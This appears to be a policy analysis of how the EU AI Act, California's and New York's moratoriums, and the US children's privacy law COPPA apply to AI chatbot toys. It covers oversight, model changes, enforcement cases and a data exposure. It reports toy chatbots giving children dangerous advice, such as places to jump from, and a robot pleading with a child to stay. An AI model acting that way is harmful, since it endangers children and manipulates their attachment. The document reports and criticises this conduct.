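The data used to train, validate and test the system must be relevant and representative enough for its purpose. A toymaker that rents a commercial language model has not seen most of the model's training data, but it can at least include young children's speech in its own test data, with their grammar, accents and frequent changes of subject.

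The technical documentation must allow an authority to judge whether the system complies, and the system must automatically record events while it operates. For a toy bear, those records could include what a child says in her bedroom, so the maker would have to keep them in a way that complies with EU privacy law, which still applies in full. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified documentation form, which notified bodies must accept.

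Of the Act's requirements, human oversight is the least suited to toys. The Act requires a design that lets people understand a system's limits, notice problems and stop it. Lawmakers were mostly thinking of trained staff in a bank or hospital. A parent at home does not count as a "deployer", the Act's term for whoever uses a system professionally. In a toy, oversight would have to mean something like an off switch, an alert to a parent's phone, or a session that ends by itself. Even with these, the parent might be in another room when the toy says something inappropriate.

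Finally, the system must be accurate, robust and secure, and the instructions must state how accurate it is. There is no agreed way to express how accurate a toy is when it talks with a young child. The obvious measure would be how often it gives unsafe answers on a published type of test, and parents could use that rate to compare toys.

FoloToy could not do much of this without its supplier's help. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on what information, technical access and assistance the supplier will give. The Omnibus introduced fines for breaching this duty. Developers of open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. A written agreement might also show an authority whether a toymaker has to use its supplier's safety tools, which PIRG could not establish.

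### Who checks the high-risk toy

The toy's ordinary conformity assessment also covers the AI, so there is no separate procedure. Under the Omnibus, a maker may assess its own toy only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all the requirements above and those in toy law.

Those standards don't exist yet. The Commission asked the European standards organizations for them in 2023. The organizations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The one standard published since then covers quality management, which the Act regulates separately from the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. If nothing changes by 2028, the maker of a high-risk toy will have to go to a notified body.

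Notified bodies for toys may lack the skills to judge a chatbot, a problem the Omnibus partly addresses. Bodies already authorized under toy law may examine high-risk AI for now if that authorization included a check of their competence and independence, but they must apply for authorization under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. They must then specify which technologies they can assess. Generative AI has its own code, and a body without that code could not examine a toy with a generative AI chatbot.

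### When a change counts as a new product

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The AI Act defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

FoloToy's switch from OpenAI's model to a chatbot from Coze would very likely count as a substantial modification under the Act, since nearly all the evidence about accuracy and risk would have come from the old model. Tightening a filter would not count if FoloToy had described such a change in advance. The FDA's change plans for medical AI work similarly. A maker could list the models it might use, test each one and switch between them freely. Kumma's web page for choosing a model would therefore be lawful if every model on it had passed.

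Under the new toy regulation, an unplanned change is a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. A new model that is safer than the old one would not meet that test, but it could still be a substantial modification under the AI Act if it made the stated accuracy figures wrong. This requirement is reasonable because it keeps the figures accurate, though it could delay an urgent fix to a dangerous toy.

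A change can count as a substantial modification no matter who makes it. If the company that runs the model updates it without notice, the toymaker may unknowingly sell a substantially modified toy. Makers of high-risk toys will need contracts that fix the model's version or guarantee a warning before it changes.

### Rules that apply to the bear and the app alike

Some of the Act's rules apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if it materially distorts their behavior in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. One example in the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act's bans is an AI toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. Companies that break this rule can be fined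 up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

This ban could cover harms designed into a product that the high-risk test misses. The Miko 3 robot told a PIRG researcher that it would be very sad if the user left, and a five-year-old is much more likely than an adult to stay because of that. An authority would not have to prove that the company meant to exploit anyone, because an effect on behavior is enough. But it would have to show that significant harm was likely. An extra half hour with a robot does not meet that standard, though hundreds might, and no study has measured their effect yet. The ban forbids putting such a product on the market but requires no check before sale, so an authority will normally learn of a breach only afterwards.

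Since August 2, 2026, companies have also had to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, reports that the Commission issued guidelines on these duties in July. A talking plush bear is obviously a machine to an adult, but a recital to the Act says companies should take account of children when a system is meant for them. A bear could easily say "I'm a computer, not a real bear" at the start of each session. A three-year-old might not understand this, and a child who does may still confide in the bear.

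Under a separate duty, companies must mark AI-generated audio, images and text so that software can recognize them. For systems on sale before August 2026, this duty has applied only since December 2. The marks may help trace a fake recording, but they do not help a child listening to a talking toy bear.

### The argument over duplicate rules

Companies complained that they would have to satisfy both the AI Act and the law covering their products, with two sets of documents, tests and reports. More than 110 EU-based businesses were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause on the high-risk rules, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The lack of standards strengthened their case, since companies cannot easily follow requirements that nobody has yet turned into tests.

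The other side argued that the AI Act and product law cover different things. In the Omnibus recitals, lawmakers wrote that the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it because it deals with problems specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behavior and poor robustness. They also pointed out that companies can already build the AI work into their existing risk and quality procedures.

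The Omnibus gave machinery makers the most relief by moving machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. Lawmakers cited the specific nature of the machinery sector and the need for simpler rules.

Toys remained under the AI Act, and the recitals give no reason. Timing probably explains part of it. The new machinery regulation applies from January 2027, so AI requirements for machinery can be added there. The new toy regulation does not apply until 2030, and until then the Commission would have had to add AI rules to the directive it replaces. Another likely reason is that the toy regulation deliberately leaves AI hazards to the AI Act. Removing toys from the AI Act without writing replacement rules would have left neither law covering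 what an AI toy says.

A toymaker could reply that the Commission might have written replacement rules for toys, as it must for machinery, and that people who understand children would write better rules for a talking bear than people who wrote rules for credit scoring. This is a fair point about human oversight, which is poorly suited to a toy in a child's bedroom. The complaint that the AI Act duplicates toy law is weaker for talking toys, because toy law has no test of conversation. It is stronger for a moving robot, because its maker must already assess the risks from moving parts.

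Lawmakers instead offered toymakers some relief. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, and it may lift the matching AI Act duties in those areas. It must also request joint standards and publish guidance on combining the procedures. From 2030, a toy's digital product passport can serve as the declaration of conformity under both laws. These measures would reduce paperwork without removing the requirement to test the chatbot.

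### The dates and the gap before them

The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk rules. *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, puts the delay at sixteen months for Annex III uses and twelve months for products.

| Date | What starts to apply to a chatbot bear |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities |
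| August 2, 2026 | Duty to make clear that the user is talking to an AI |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including emotion recognition |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products, including toys |
| August 1, 2030 | New toy regulation, with its duty to consider children's vulnerabilities to AI |

Until August 2028, a chatbot bear sold in Europe is subject to the AI Act's ban and disclosure duty and to the general safety requirement of the 2009 toy directive. EU general product safety law covers matters that toy law does not, such as accident reports. An authority could use the general safety requirement against a bear that tells a child where to find knives. But the directive requires makers to analyze only a list of hazards before sale, such as chemicals and radioactivity, and the list does not mention AI. A maker may therefore never have considered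 what its bear would say.

Between August 2028 and August 2030, the high-risk duties will apply alongside the old toy directive. The directive has the same two assessment procedures as the new regulation, so the classification should work the same way. A maker might object that recital 15, the Commission's clearest support, belongs to a law that does not yet apply, but the Omnibus rule on self-assessment would still count against that objection.

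If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a toy model before August 2, 2028, it may go on selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the AI system's design. It could launch a talking bear in July 2028 and sell identical ones for years. The exemption may not last long for a toy that relies on a commercial chatbot, because the companies that run commercial AI models regularly retire old versions, and switching to a new one could count as a significant change. A recital to the AI Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A toymaker that hosts its own AI model could keep the same one running indefinitely, and its toy would stay exempt as long as the system's design did not change significantly.

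## Temporary bans on AI chatbot toys

The EU will let toymakers keep selling chatbot toys while it works out how to test them. California and New York will ban sales before settling the rules. California's ban lasts four years from January 1, 2027, and New York's five years from February 22, 2027.

Both laws are moratoriums. Unlike approval and certification requirements, they ban a chatbot toy however well it performs in tests.

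Banning a whole class of toys is crude, but it avoids most of the difficulties of testing a chatbot. Nobody has to decide how many bad conversations in a million are tolerable, or repeat the tests when a supplier changes its model. An enforcer only needs to show that the toy belongs to the banned class. In New York, the attorney general doesn't have to prove that a toy has injured anyone.

A moratorium also has an end date, unlike the nationwide ban that Utah congressman Blake Moore proposed in April 2026. His bill would ban making, importing or selling any children's toy or childcare article that contains an AI chatbot (Office of Congressman Blake Moore, *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, 2026).

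### What the two laws prohibit

California's bill, SB 867, received one vote against it in the final Assembly vote and none in the Senate, and the governor signed it on September 10, 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB867*, 2026). GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces the final text. On November 24, New York's governor signed that state's ban, the text of which is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

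| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | January 1, 2031 | Five years after it takes effect, in February 2032 |
| Covered toys | Physical products designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16 | Products designed or intended for play by children 12 or younger, the federal definition |
| Covered chatbots | A "companion chatbot", which gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions | An "AI companion" that is "embedded in or integrated with" the toy |
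| Exceptions | Customer service and business tools, video game characters that talk only about the game, and voice assistants in stand-alone speakers that form no relationship | None of its own, beyond any limits in the definition of an AI companion |
| Banned acts | Making, selling, exchanging, stocking for sale, or offering to a retailer | Making, selling, exchanging, holding for sale, or distributing in the state |
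| Who can sue | Anyone who suffers an actual injury from a violation | The attorney general |
| What they can win | A court order, legal fees, and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | A court order and up to $15,000 a day for each violation |
| Duty to study the toys or write a standard | None | None |

Each state took its definition of a chatbot from an earlier law. California's comes from SB 243, its 2025 law on companion chatbots. New York's comes from a law on systems that, according to WSHU (2025), simulate human relationships, such as AI friends or romantic partners.

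The two states' laws affect different companies. California's ban binds everyone, including shops. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026), the California Retailers Association asked for a rule that would make a shop liable only if it knew that a product broke the law. The final text has no such rule, so a shop could be liable for a doll that it didn't know contained a chatbot.

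New York's ban also binds shops, but the attorney general may sue only an "operator", meaning a company that operates or provides the AI companion in a toy. A shop that sells a boxed bear could argue that it does neither. That argument has some force, because the bill the New York State Senate first printed in March 2026 would have let the attorney general sue anyone who broke the law. The threat to makers is serious, since the maximum penalty for one day equals the price of about 150 Kummas.

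California's ban formally applies before sale, but it relies on private lawsuits, so much of its enforcement will start with a dissatisfied customer. A parent might claim the price of an unlawful toy as an injury, though a court would have to agree. Public prosecutors can probably also enforce the ban through the state's general law against unfair business practices.

New York legislators originally planned to study the toys during the ban. The March bill would have required four state offices to report within four years on fifteen subjects, including emotional dependency, the replacement of human contact, and whether parents use parental controls. The amended bill dropped the report, but the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), a press release from the sponsor, still described an interagency task force that would study the toys.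 The law authorizes rules needed to carry out the ban, a much smaller task than writing a safety standard.

Other legislatures have moved more slowly. In June 2026, Pennsylvania Representative Joe Ciresi introduced a bill for a three-year moratorium, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Ciresi proposes moratorium on AI chatbots in children's toys*. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows the bill in committee with ten sponsors, all Democrats. Maryland's proposal for safety assessments instead of a ban failed, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*. States are regulating chatbots in general more quickly. The Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026) counted at least ten other states that had passed laws on companion chatbots or similar technology by June.

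### Products at the edge of the definitions

Suppose a company sells a plush bear that is only a wireless speaker, along with a tablet chatbot app that talks through it. Under New York's wording, the chatbot is probably "integrated with" the bear. In California, the toy must "include" the chatbot for the ban to apply, and the company could argue that the bear includes only a speaker. But nearly every AI toy gets its replies from a distant server, so the ban would cover almost nothing if "include" meant physically contain. A court would probably look at whether the company sold the bear and the app to work together. If a parent connected a general chatbot to an ordinary speaker in a bear, neither law would apply.

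A toy for 16-year-olds falls outside both the California and New York bans, and one for 14-year-olds falls only under California's. An age label alone doesn't determine whether a toy is covered under California's definition or the federal one that New York uses. California's covers products designed *or* marketed for younger children, so a cuddly bear marked "16+" could still qualify.

A companion device intended for adults remains legal even if a child uses it every day, because both definitions depend on the intended user. Giella reports that Amazon, too, left AI companions for adults on sale when it removed children's AI toys. If sellers start describing the same plush robots as gifts for lonely adults, enforcers will have to argue about whether the robots' design shows that they are intended for children.

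The bans are harder to enforce against foreign sellers. New York's covers online retailers as well as physical shops (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). The attorney general could sue a company that ships talking bears from China to Brooklyn but might never collect the money, so pressure on the big online marketplaces would probably achieve more. Families can also buy a toy in New Jersey, since neither New York's law nor California's punishes owning one. Both states also forbid manufacture, so a careful company in Los Angeles can't make a talking bear there for sale in Texas, while a careless company in Shenzhen can still make one for that market.

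The most awkward boundary in California's definition concerns memory, because the definition describes a chatbot that can sustain a relationship "across multiple interactions". A toy that forgot the child after every session might not qualify, and its maker could then sell it legally. This makes some sense as a design rule because it discourages toys that act as a child's friend, but a toy without memory can still explain how to light a match. The definition suits the slow harms of attachment better than the immediate harms that brought AI toys to legislators' attention.

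Neither ban clearly covers toys that families already own. The bans prohibit making, selling and similar steps, but not running the servers for toys already sold. A robot given as a gift this Christmas can keep talking until 2031, and its maker can change its AI model as often as it likes.

### The case for waiting

Supporters of a moratorium argue that AI toys may cause severe harm that is hard to undo, that no safety standard covers what the toys say, that writing one will take years, and that children lose little in the meantime because they have other toys.

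Chatbot toys pose a danger of quick, irreversible harm. The New York sponsor's press release describes a tester who told the Miko robot about jumping from a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. Miko suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and added a reminder to be safe. The evidence for slower harm is weaker. California's pediatricians told legislators that companion chatbots are built to simulate emotional attachment, but the surveys and studies they cited mostly concern adolescents. The suicides that the committee's analysis describes at length were also of teenagers, who had confided in chatbots. A three-year-old with a chatbot toy may be more vulnerable than a teenager with an app, or may lose interest within a week.

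The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, compares fears about AI toys to earlier ones about talking dolls, Tamagotchis (digital pets of the 1990s), smart speakers and video feeds. A post in its *AI and Health Care* series argues that parental guidance, clear information and market pressure made those earlier problems manageable. It adds that imaginary friends are generally associated with better social skills, and that preschoolers in one long-term study learned more language from a robot that behaved like a social partner.

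How reassuring this record is depends on whether AI toys share the features that made the earlier ones manageable. A parent could learn everything a Tamagotchi did in an afternoon, which nobody can do with a chatbot. Video feeds are a strange example of a solved problem, since people still argue bitterly about what they do to children. A child invents everything an imaginary friend says, whereas a company decides how an AI friend behaves. The Cato post itself warns that such a toy could encourage obsessive play or sell subscriptions. The language study is better evidence, though it supports robots built for teaching more than the products on sale. In Giella (2026), *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York*, R.J. Cross of PIRG can imagine a place for truly educational AI toys but says that today's are general-purpose chatbots designed to be a child's friend.

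Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, makes a narrower objection about attachment in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (2026). Hinduja points out that children have always loved stuffed animals and that developmental researchers consider this healthy. The content of the toy's replies is new, but ordinary standards could govern it. I think this is right about replies that discuss matches or sex. It is less convincing about a robot that pleads with a child to stay, because those replies are designed to strengthen the attachment.

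### Whether the time will produce a standard

No one seriously disputes that a standard is missing, but the Reason Foundation, another libertarian group, draws a different conclusion from the gap. Its *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) recommends regulating AI the way California's toy laws normally work, by identifying a hazard, setting a limit and holding makers to it. It also argues that a ban removes any reason to compete on safety, since no amount of safety makes a toy legal. Hinduja gives the example of a toy that shows parents every transcript and deletes it after 90 days, which the ban treats the same as a toy with no protections.

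The sponsors reply that standards take time to write. In *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, published by the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, California's sponsor said that "SB 867 hits the pause button." The EU's standards bodies have already missed their deadlines for high-risk AI, which supports the sponsors' point about time. But a pause helps only if someone uses it to develop standards, and neither state has assigned anyone to do so. Private groups may do some of this work. The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026) reports that the Toy Association opposes moratoriums and supports study instead.

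In *New Study of AI Toys Highlights Need for Padilla's Proposed Moratorium*, a statement from his office, Senator Steve Padilla wanted to stop AI toys "until they are proven safe for kids". But his law expires on January 1, 2031, whether or not anyone has proved them safe. If the legislature does nothing, the toys can return without a new safety test. Companies that expect this have little reason to help write a strict standard. They would have a strong reason to help if the ban ended only when a named agency had adopted a test, but an agency that never finished would make the ban permanent. Legislators could limit that risk by setting a deadline and requiring the agency to explain any delay.

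### What children lose by waiting

A child who can't have a chatbot bear still has dolls, blocks and puzzles, and the New York sponsor argues that these teach problem-solving and social skills that a chatbot toy cannot. This is the strongest of the four claims, since delaying a toy does much less harm than delaying a drug. But neither law has an exception for children who might lose more, such as those who have trouble speaking.

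Hinduja worries that some children will turn to a chatbot on a phone instead. In a study by Hinduja and Justin Patchin, three in five US teenagers had used a conversational chatbot, and nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience. A phone is an obvious substitute for a 14-year-old in California, but a four-year-old seems more likely to end up with a silent bear. California and New York also regulate chatbots outside toys, and in October 2026 New York barred companies from offering children features that foster emotional dependency or lead to sexual conversations. The difference in protection between toys and apps is therefore smaller in those states than Hinduja's argument implies.

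### Whether a ban destroys the evidence

Hinduja's main objection is that a ban prevents the use that would provide evidence. A short laboratory test cannot show how a year of ordinary play affects a child, so California would know about as little in 2031 as it does now. Hinduja adds that public testing already works, citing how quickly Kumma was fixed.

Kumma's repair is weaker evidence than it seems, because it came only after families had bought the bear, and Alilo's bunny failed again even though its maker had promised a review.

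The point about evidence is more serious, but researchers have learned very little from ordinary sales so far. AI toys were on the US market throughout 2025 and 2026, yet Hinduja says researchers still have very little to offer on them. A sale does not record who bought the toy, how often the child talked to it or what the child was like beforehand. The Cambridge study that Hinduja praises was based on watching 14 young children play, which requires some toys and willing parents but not a mass market.

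A longer study would not need a ban either. As a rule of thumb, researchers who want a good chance of detecting a small effect (such as 0.2 standard deviations on a test of social skills) need about 16 / 0.2² = 400 children in each group. A study with two groups would need about 800 families, plus some to replace those who drop out. Researchers could recruit them outside California and New York, since only about one in six Americans lives in those two states. If most states copied the ban, or Congress passed Moore's bill, researchers would have fewer such families to recruit, or none.

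The laws could still hinder research in the two states. Neither exempts research, and a university that handed out chatbot bears in Buffalo might be "distributing" them. California's list of banned acts leaves more room for lending toys for free. A one-line exemption for supervised studies would answer much of Hinduja's objection. It would also respect the view of Children Now (2026), which sponsored California's bill, that companies should not use children as experimental subjects, because in a supervised study parents agree to the risks, an ethics board reviews the plan, and someone can stop the study.

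### What legislators would need to know by 2031

California's legislators will have to decide by late summer 2030, when their session ends, whether to extend the ban, replace it or let it lapse. A study that follows children for two years would have to start by early 2028 to report in time. At the end of 2026, neither state had ordered such a study.

Some of the questions could be answered within months. A laboratory could test whether the best available toys can answer thousands of questions about matches, knives and sex without giving a dangerous reply, and how quickly their guardrails weaken in long sessions. Legislators would also need to know whether the results still held after a model update. If several makers' toys passed repeatedly, these immediate hazards would no longer justify banning every toy, but if none did, legislators would have a strong reason to extend the ban.

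The questions that take longer to answer are mostly the ones New York cut from its bill, such as whether the toys replace time with other people and whether parents use the controls they get. Studies should compare features, like long memory or protests when a child leaves, rather than particular toys, which change too fast. A finding that children with a talking toy spend less time with friends would still be useful to legislators in 2031, as would a finding of no difference from a study large enough to detect one.

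The ban might protect some children from harm even without new research. But if few children would have owned the toys without the ban, comparing all California children with those elsewhere would almost certainly show no difference, whether or not the ban worked. To judge the ban, legislators would need evidence about children who own these toys. They would also need to have chosen an agency that could act on the findings.

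## The US children's privacy law and its enforcement

California and New York will control AI toys by keeping them out of shops, while COPPA, the US children's privacy law, regulates how companies behave once they are selling. A company can start selling a talking bear without showing anyone how it handles children's data, but it must follow COPPA's rules from the first conversation, and the federal government can sue it if it doesn't.

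### Whom the rules cover

Congress left the details of COPPA to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose rule took effect in April 2000. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended that rule for the first time since 2013. The FTC began the review that led to the amendments in July 2019, asking, among other things, how the rule should treat voice-enabled devices. Companies had until April 22, 2026, almost seven years after the review began, to comply with most of the changes.

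The current text of the *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The rule covers commercial websites and online services, but only if the company directs the service to children or actually knows that it is collecting a child's personal information. It therefore covers a talking teddy bear through its app and servers, but not a silent one.

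To decide whether a service is directed to children, the FTC looks at evidence such as subject matter, animated characters and advertising. The 2025 amendments added marketing plans, customer reviews and the ages of people who use similar services. Sellers will find it harder to avoid the law by labeling a toy "16+", because a parent's review saying that their four-year-old loves it is now evidence too. Even without a stated age range, a cuddly bear like Kumma that chats and tells stories would very probably count as directed to children.

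The company that supplies the chatbot model counts as a third party only if it uses the child's words for purposes beyond keeping the toy running, such as training new models. Stricter consent rules then apply.

### Notice, consent and limits on data

Before collecting anything, the company must send the parent a notice of what it will collect, how it will use the information and who else may receive it. It must then obtain "verifiable parental consent", using a method reasonably designed to reach a parent rather than the child. Accepted methods include a signed form, a card payment, a call with trained staff and a check of identity documents. An email with a follow-up confirmation is enough only if the company does not disclose the data to third parties.

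The buyer of a toy may not be the child's parent. Pendley's grandparent can pay for a bear by card but has no authority to consent for the child, so the maker will usually have to ask a parent for consent during setup, typically in a phone app. Consent is harder to get for visiting friends, whose voices the bear may also record and whose parents may never have heard of it.

Even with a parent's consent, the company may not make a game or prize depend on the child giving more information than the activity reasonably needs. It may keep the information only as long as reasonably necessary for the original purpose, and never indefinitely. Under the amended rule, it must publish a written retention policy that gives its business reasons for keeping the data and a timeframe for deleting it. A parent can ask to see the data, have it deleted and stop further collection, but the company may then end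 the service, and the child's bear could stop talking.

The amendments also added biometric identifiers, including voiceprints, to the definition of personal information. A voiceprint is a record that lets software recognize a person by voice. A toy that told two sisters apart by their voices would probably need a voiceprint for each.

The most important change for AI toys is that a company now needs a parent's separate consent before it gives a child's information to a third party. Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement*, a law firm's note, describes an exception for disclosures "integral" to the service, a word the rule does not define. Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) explains that the FTC, in its commentary, does not consider disclosure for training AI to be integral. A parent can therefore let a toy bear talk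 to a child while refusing to let another company train its models on what the child says.

The separate consent covers only disclosure, so a toymaker that trained its own model on the conversations would apparently need just the general consent, as long as its notice mentioned the training.

The rule also has a gap when a toymaker changes suppliers. A company must ask parents for consent again after a "material" change in its practices, but The Toy Association's *Updated COPPA Rule Requirements Take Effect April 22* (2026) notes that, according to the FTC's commentary, adding a new recipient of the data is not by itself a material change. If parents had already agreed to share data with AI providers, a switch like Kumma's from OpenAI to Coze might require only an updated online notice. The FTC could still treat the switch as material if the new supplier used the children's words in a new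 way.

### When a toy may listen without consent

A recording of a child's voice is personal information, so in principle a company needs a parent's permission before a child can ask a device anything aloud. In its *Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding the Applicability of the COPPA Rule* (2017), the FTC said that in some circumstances it would not sue over recordings collected without consent. The amended rule contains a similar exception, under which the company may use the recording only to respond to the child's request, must delete it immediately afterwards, and may not disclose it or collect other personal information with it. The company must also describe the practice in its online notice.

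The exception suits voice search better than a companion toy, which usually keeps the latest messages as text so that it can follow the conversation. The text is not a recording, but what a child says about herself becomes personal information once the company combines it with an identifier such as the toy's serial number. The company will almost certainly need a parent's consent for a toy that remembers a child's dog and best friend from one day to the next, but might not for one that forgets everything after each answer. Privacy law thus favors a design that also limits how far a conversation can drift toward sex or weapons.

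### Apitor, from conduct to order

Apitor Technology, a Shenzhen company, sells programmable robots for children aged 6 to 14. The Justice Department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) sets out the allegations, which Apitor neither admitted nor denied. The robots depend on a phone app, as many AI toys do, though the complaint mentions no chatbot.

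Apitor's app required children with Android phones to turn on location sharing before it would connect to the robot. The app included JPush, a software package from the Chinese company Jiguang. Once location sharing was on, the app began sending the child's precise location to JPush's servers in the background. Jiguang's privacy policy allowed it to use such data for advertising and to share it with others.

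Apitor did not tell parents about this or ask for their consent. The company stated in its privacy policy that it was committed to complying with COPPA, and the government cited this as evidence that Apitor knew the law.

The FTC voted 3–0 to refer the case to the Justice Department, which filed the complaint and a settlement on September 2, 2025. A court had entered the order by the end of that month, according to the Justice Department's *Stipulated Court Order Resolves Allegations that Chinese Toy Maker Apitor Technology Co* (2025). Apitor had sold the toys since at least 2022, and the complaint includes Amazon screenshots from April 2024, so the government probably investigated the company for well over a year. A child who was ten when she got a robot in early 2022 was 13 by the time of the order, too old to be covered by COPPA.

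The Justice Department's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2025) gives the terms of the order against Apitor. The company had 60 days to delete the personal information of its Android users unless it had obtained parental consent. It must send a sworn compliance report after one year and, for ten years, report changes in its corporate structure that could affect compliance. FTC staff may pose as customers to check its compliance. Apitor must also make sure that any outside software it uses complies with COPPA, which would matter a great deal to a toymaker that rents its chatbot from another company.

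The order set a penalty of $500,000 and suspended all of it because Apitor could not pay. The company will owe the full sum if it lied about its finances. The law firm Finnegan puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation, and the government counts each unlawful collection separately. If the app had sent the location of 1,000 children once each, the maximum would have been about $53 million.

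Deletion could not undo everything either. The order binds Apitor and those acting with it, but Jiguang already had the location data, and its policy let it share the data with others.

### How other cases compare

The FTC brought an earlier case against VTech, which makes electronic learning toys, after a hacker broke into its systems in 2015 and took data on millions of children. It also sued Amazon over its voice assistant, Alexa, alleging that the company kept children's recordings for years and did not fully honor parents' requests to delete data.

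In the Disney case, the FTC alleged that Disney had failed to mark some of its YouTube videos as made for children, which allowed the collection of young viewers' data for personalized ads. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), YouTube told Disney in mid-2020 that it had corrected the labels on more than 300 videos, but Disney kept its labeling policy. The Justice Department's *Disney Agrees to $10M Civil Penalty and Injunction* reports that a court later entered the order.

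| Case | From conduct to settlement | Penalty | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTech | Hack in November 2015, settlement in January 2018: about two years | $650,000 | A security program with outside audits for 20 years |
| Amazon Alexa | Children's speakers on sale from 2018, settlement in 2023: about five years | $25 million | Deletion of inactive children's accounts and some recordings, and limits on using such data to improve products |
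| Disney | YouTube's warning in mid-2020, settlement in September 2025: about five years | $10 million | Parental consent, and a program for labeling videos correctly |
| Apitor | Toys on sale since at least 2022, settlement in September 2025: about three years | $500,000, all suspended | Deletion within 60 days, and reporting duties for up to ten years |

The starting points are not quite comparable, because a company's first violation can come long before a hack or a warning. But none of these cases ended within two years, and an AI toy may run on several different models in that time.

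Large cases can take longer still. The government sued TikTok in 2024, and the Justice Department (2026) announced a $400 million settlement in August 2026. Part of the money depended on a court canceling an earlier order against TikTok's predecessor, Musical.ly. A judge refused to approve the deal a month after the announcement, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

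The FTC does not appear to have brought any COPPA case in 2026 against the maker of an AI toy or a chatbot, but it has been gathering information. In September 2025 it ordered seven AI companies to answer questions about their chatbots (Alston & Bird, 2025). In a March 2026 letter, a group of senators supported this inquiry, said they were particularly worried about chatbot toys for young children, and urged the agency to use its full authority against companies that mislead parents (U.S. Senate, 2026).

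The FTC is unlikely to issue new AI rules soon. Christopher Mufarrige, head of its consumer protection bureau, said in January that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among its planned rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026). The agency could still enforce COPPA against a talking toy, and Mufarrige (2026) said in a March speech that it does not hesitate to litigate when it cannot reach a good settlement.

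### The Bondu exposure

Bondu sells a plush toy that chats with children. In January 2026, two security researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, found that anyone with an ordinary Google account could log in to a company web page and read about 50,000 of the toys' conversations. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) reports that the page held transcripts from virtually every child who had used the toy. The records included names, birth dates and family details, according to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*. Bondu closed the page quickly and said it had found no sign that anyone except the researchers had accessed it.

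The clearest problem under COPPA is security. The rule has long required reasonable procedures to keep children's information confidential, and a page open to anyone with a Gmail address seems very unlikely to meet that standard. The amended rule also requires a company to name someone to run a written security program, look for risks at least once a year and regularly test its safeguards. A simple test with an outside account would have found the fault. But the exposure came to light about three months before the deadline for complying with the amended rule, so the FTC would probably have to rely on the older, vaguer duty.

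A second issue is access within the company. Senator Maggie Hassan, who wrote to Bondu with questions, quoted a statement that the whole team shared customer support work and so "they all had access". The amended rule requires safeguards that match the amount and sensitivity of the data, and a child's private conversations with a stuffed animal are among the most sensitive data a toy company can hold.

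The size of the archive also raises the question of why Bondu still had so many transcripts. The company could answer that parents want to read them or that staff need them to find bad replies, and a toymaker that deletes everything does lose evidence it needs to monitor safety after sale. The rule allows a company to keep data for a specific purpose, but the company has to justify keeping it.

Parental consent would not have helped, because parents who let Bondu store the chats did not agree to make them public. The COPPA rule does not require a company to tell parents or the FTC about an exposure, although state data breach laws may. The public learned of this exposure because two researchers investigated and reported it.

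Other AI toy companies besides Bondu also have doubtful data practices. *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* (Amir, 2026) reported warnings that the apps for such toys collect personal data. In December, Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) listed privacy risks among the findings of new tests. COPPA does not ban tracking outright, so whether those apps broke the law depends largely on what their makers told parents and whether the parents agreed.

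### What a safe harbor seal means

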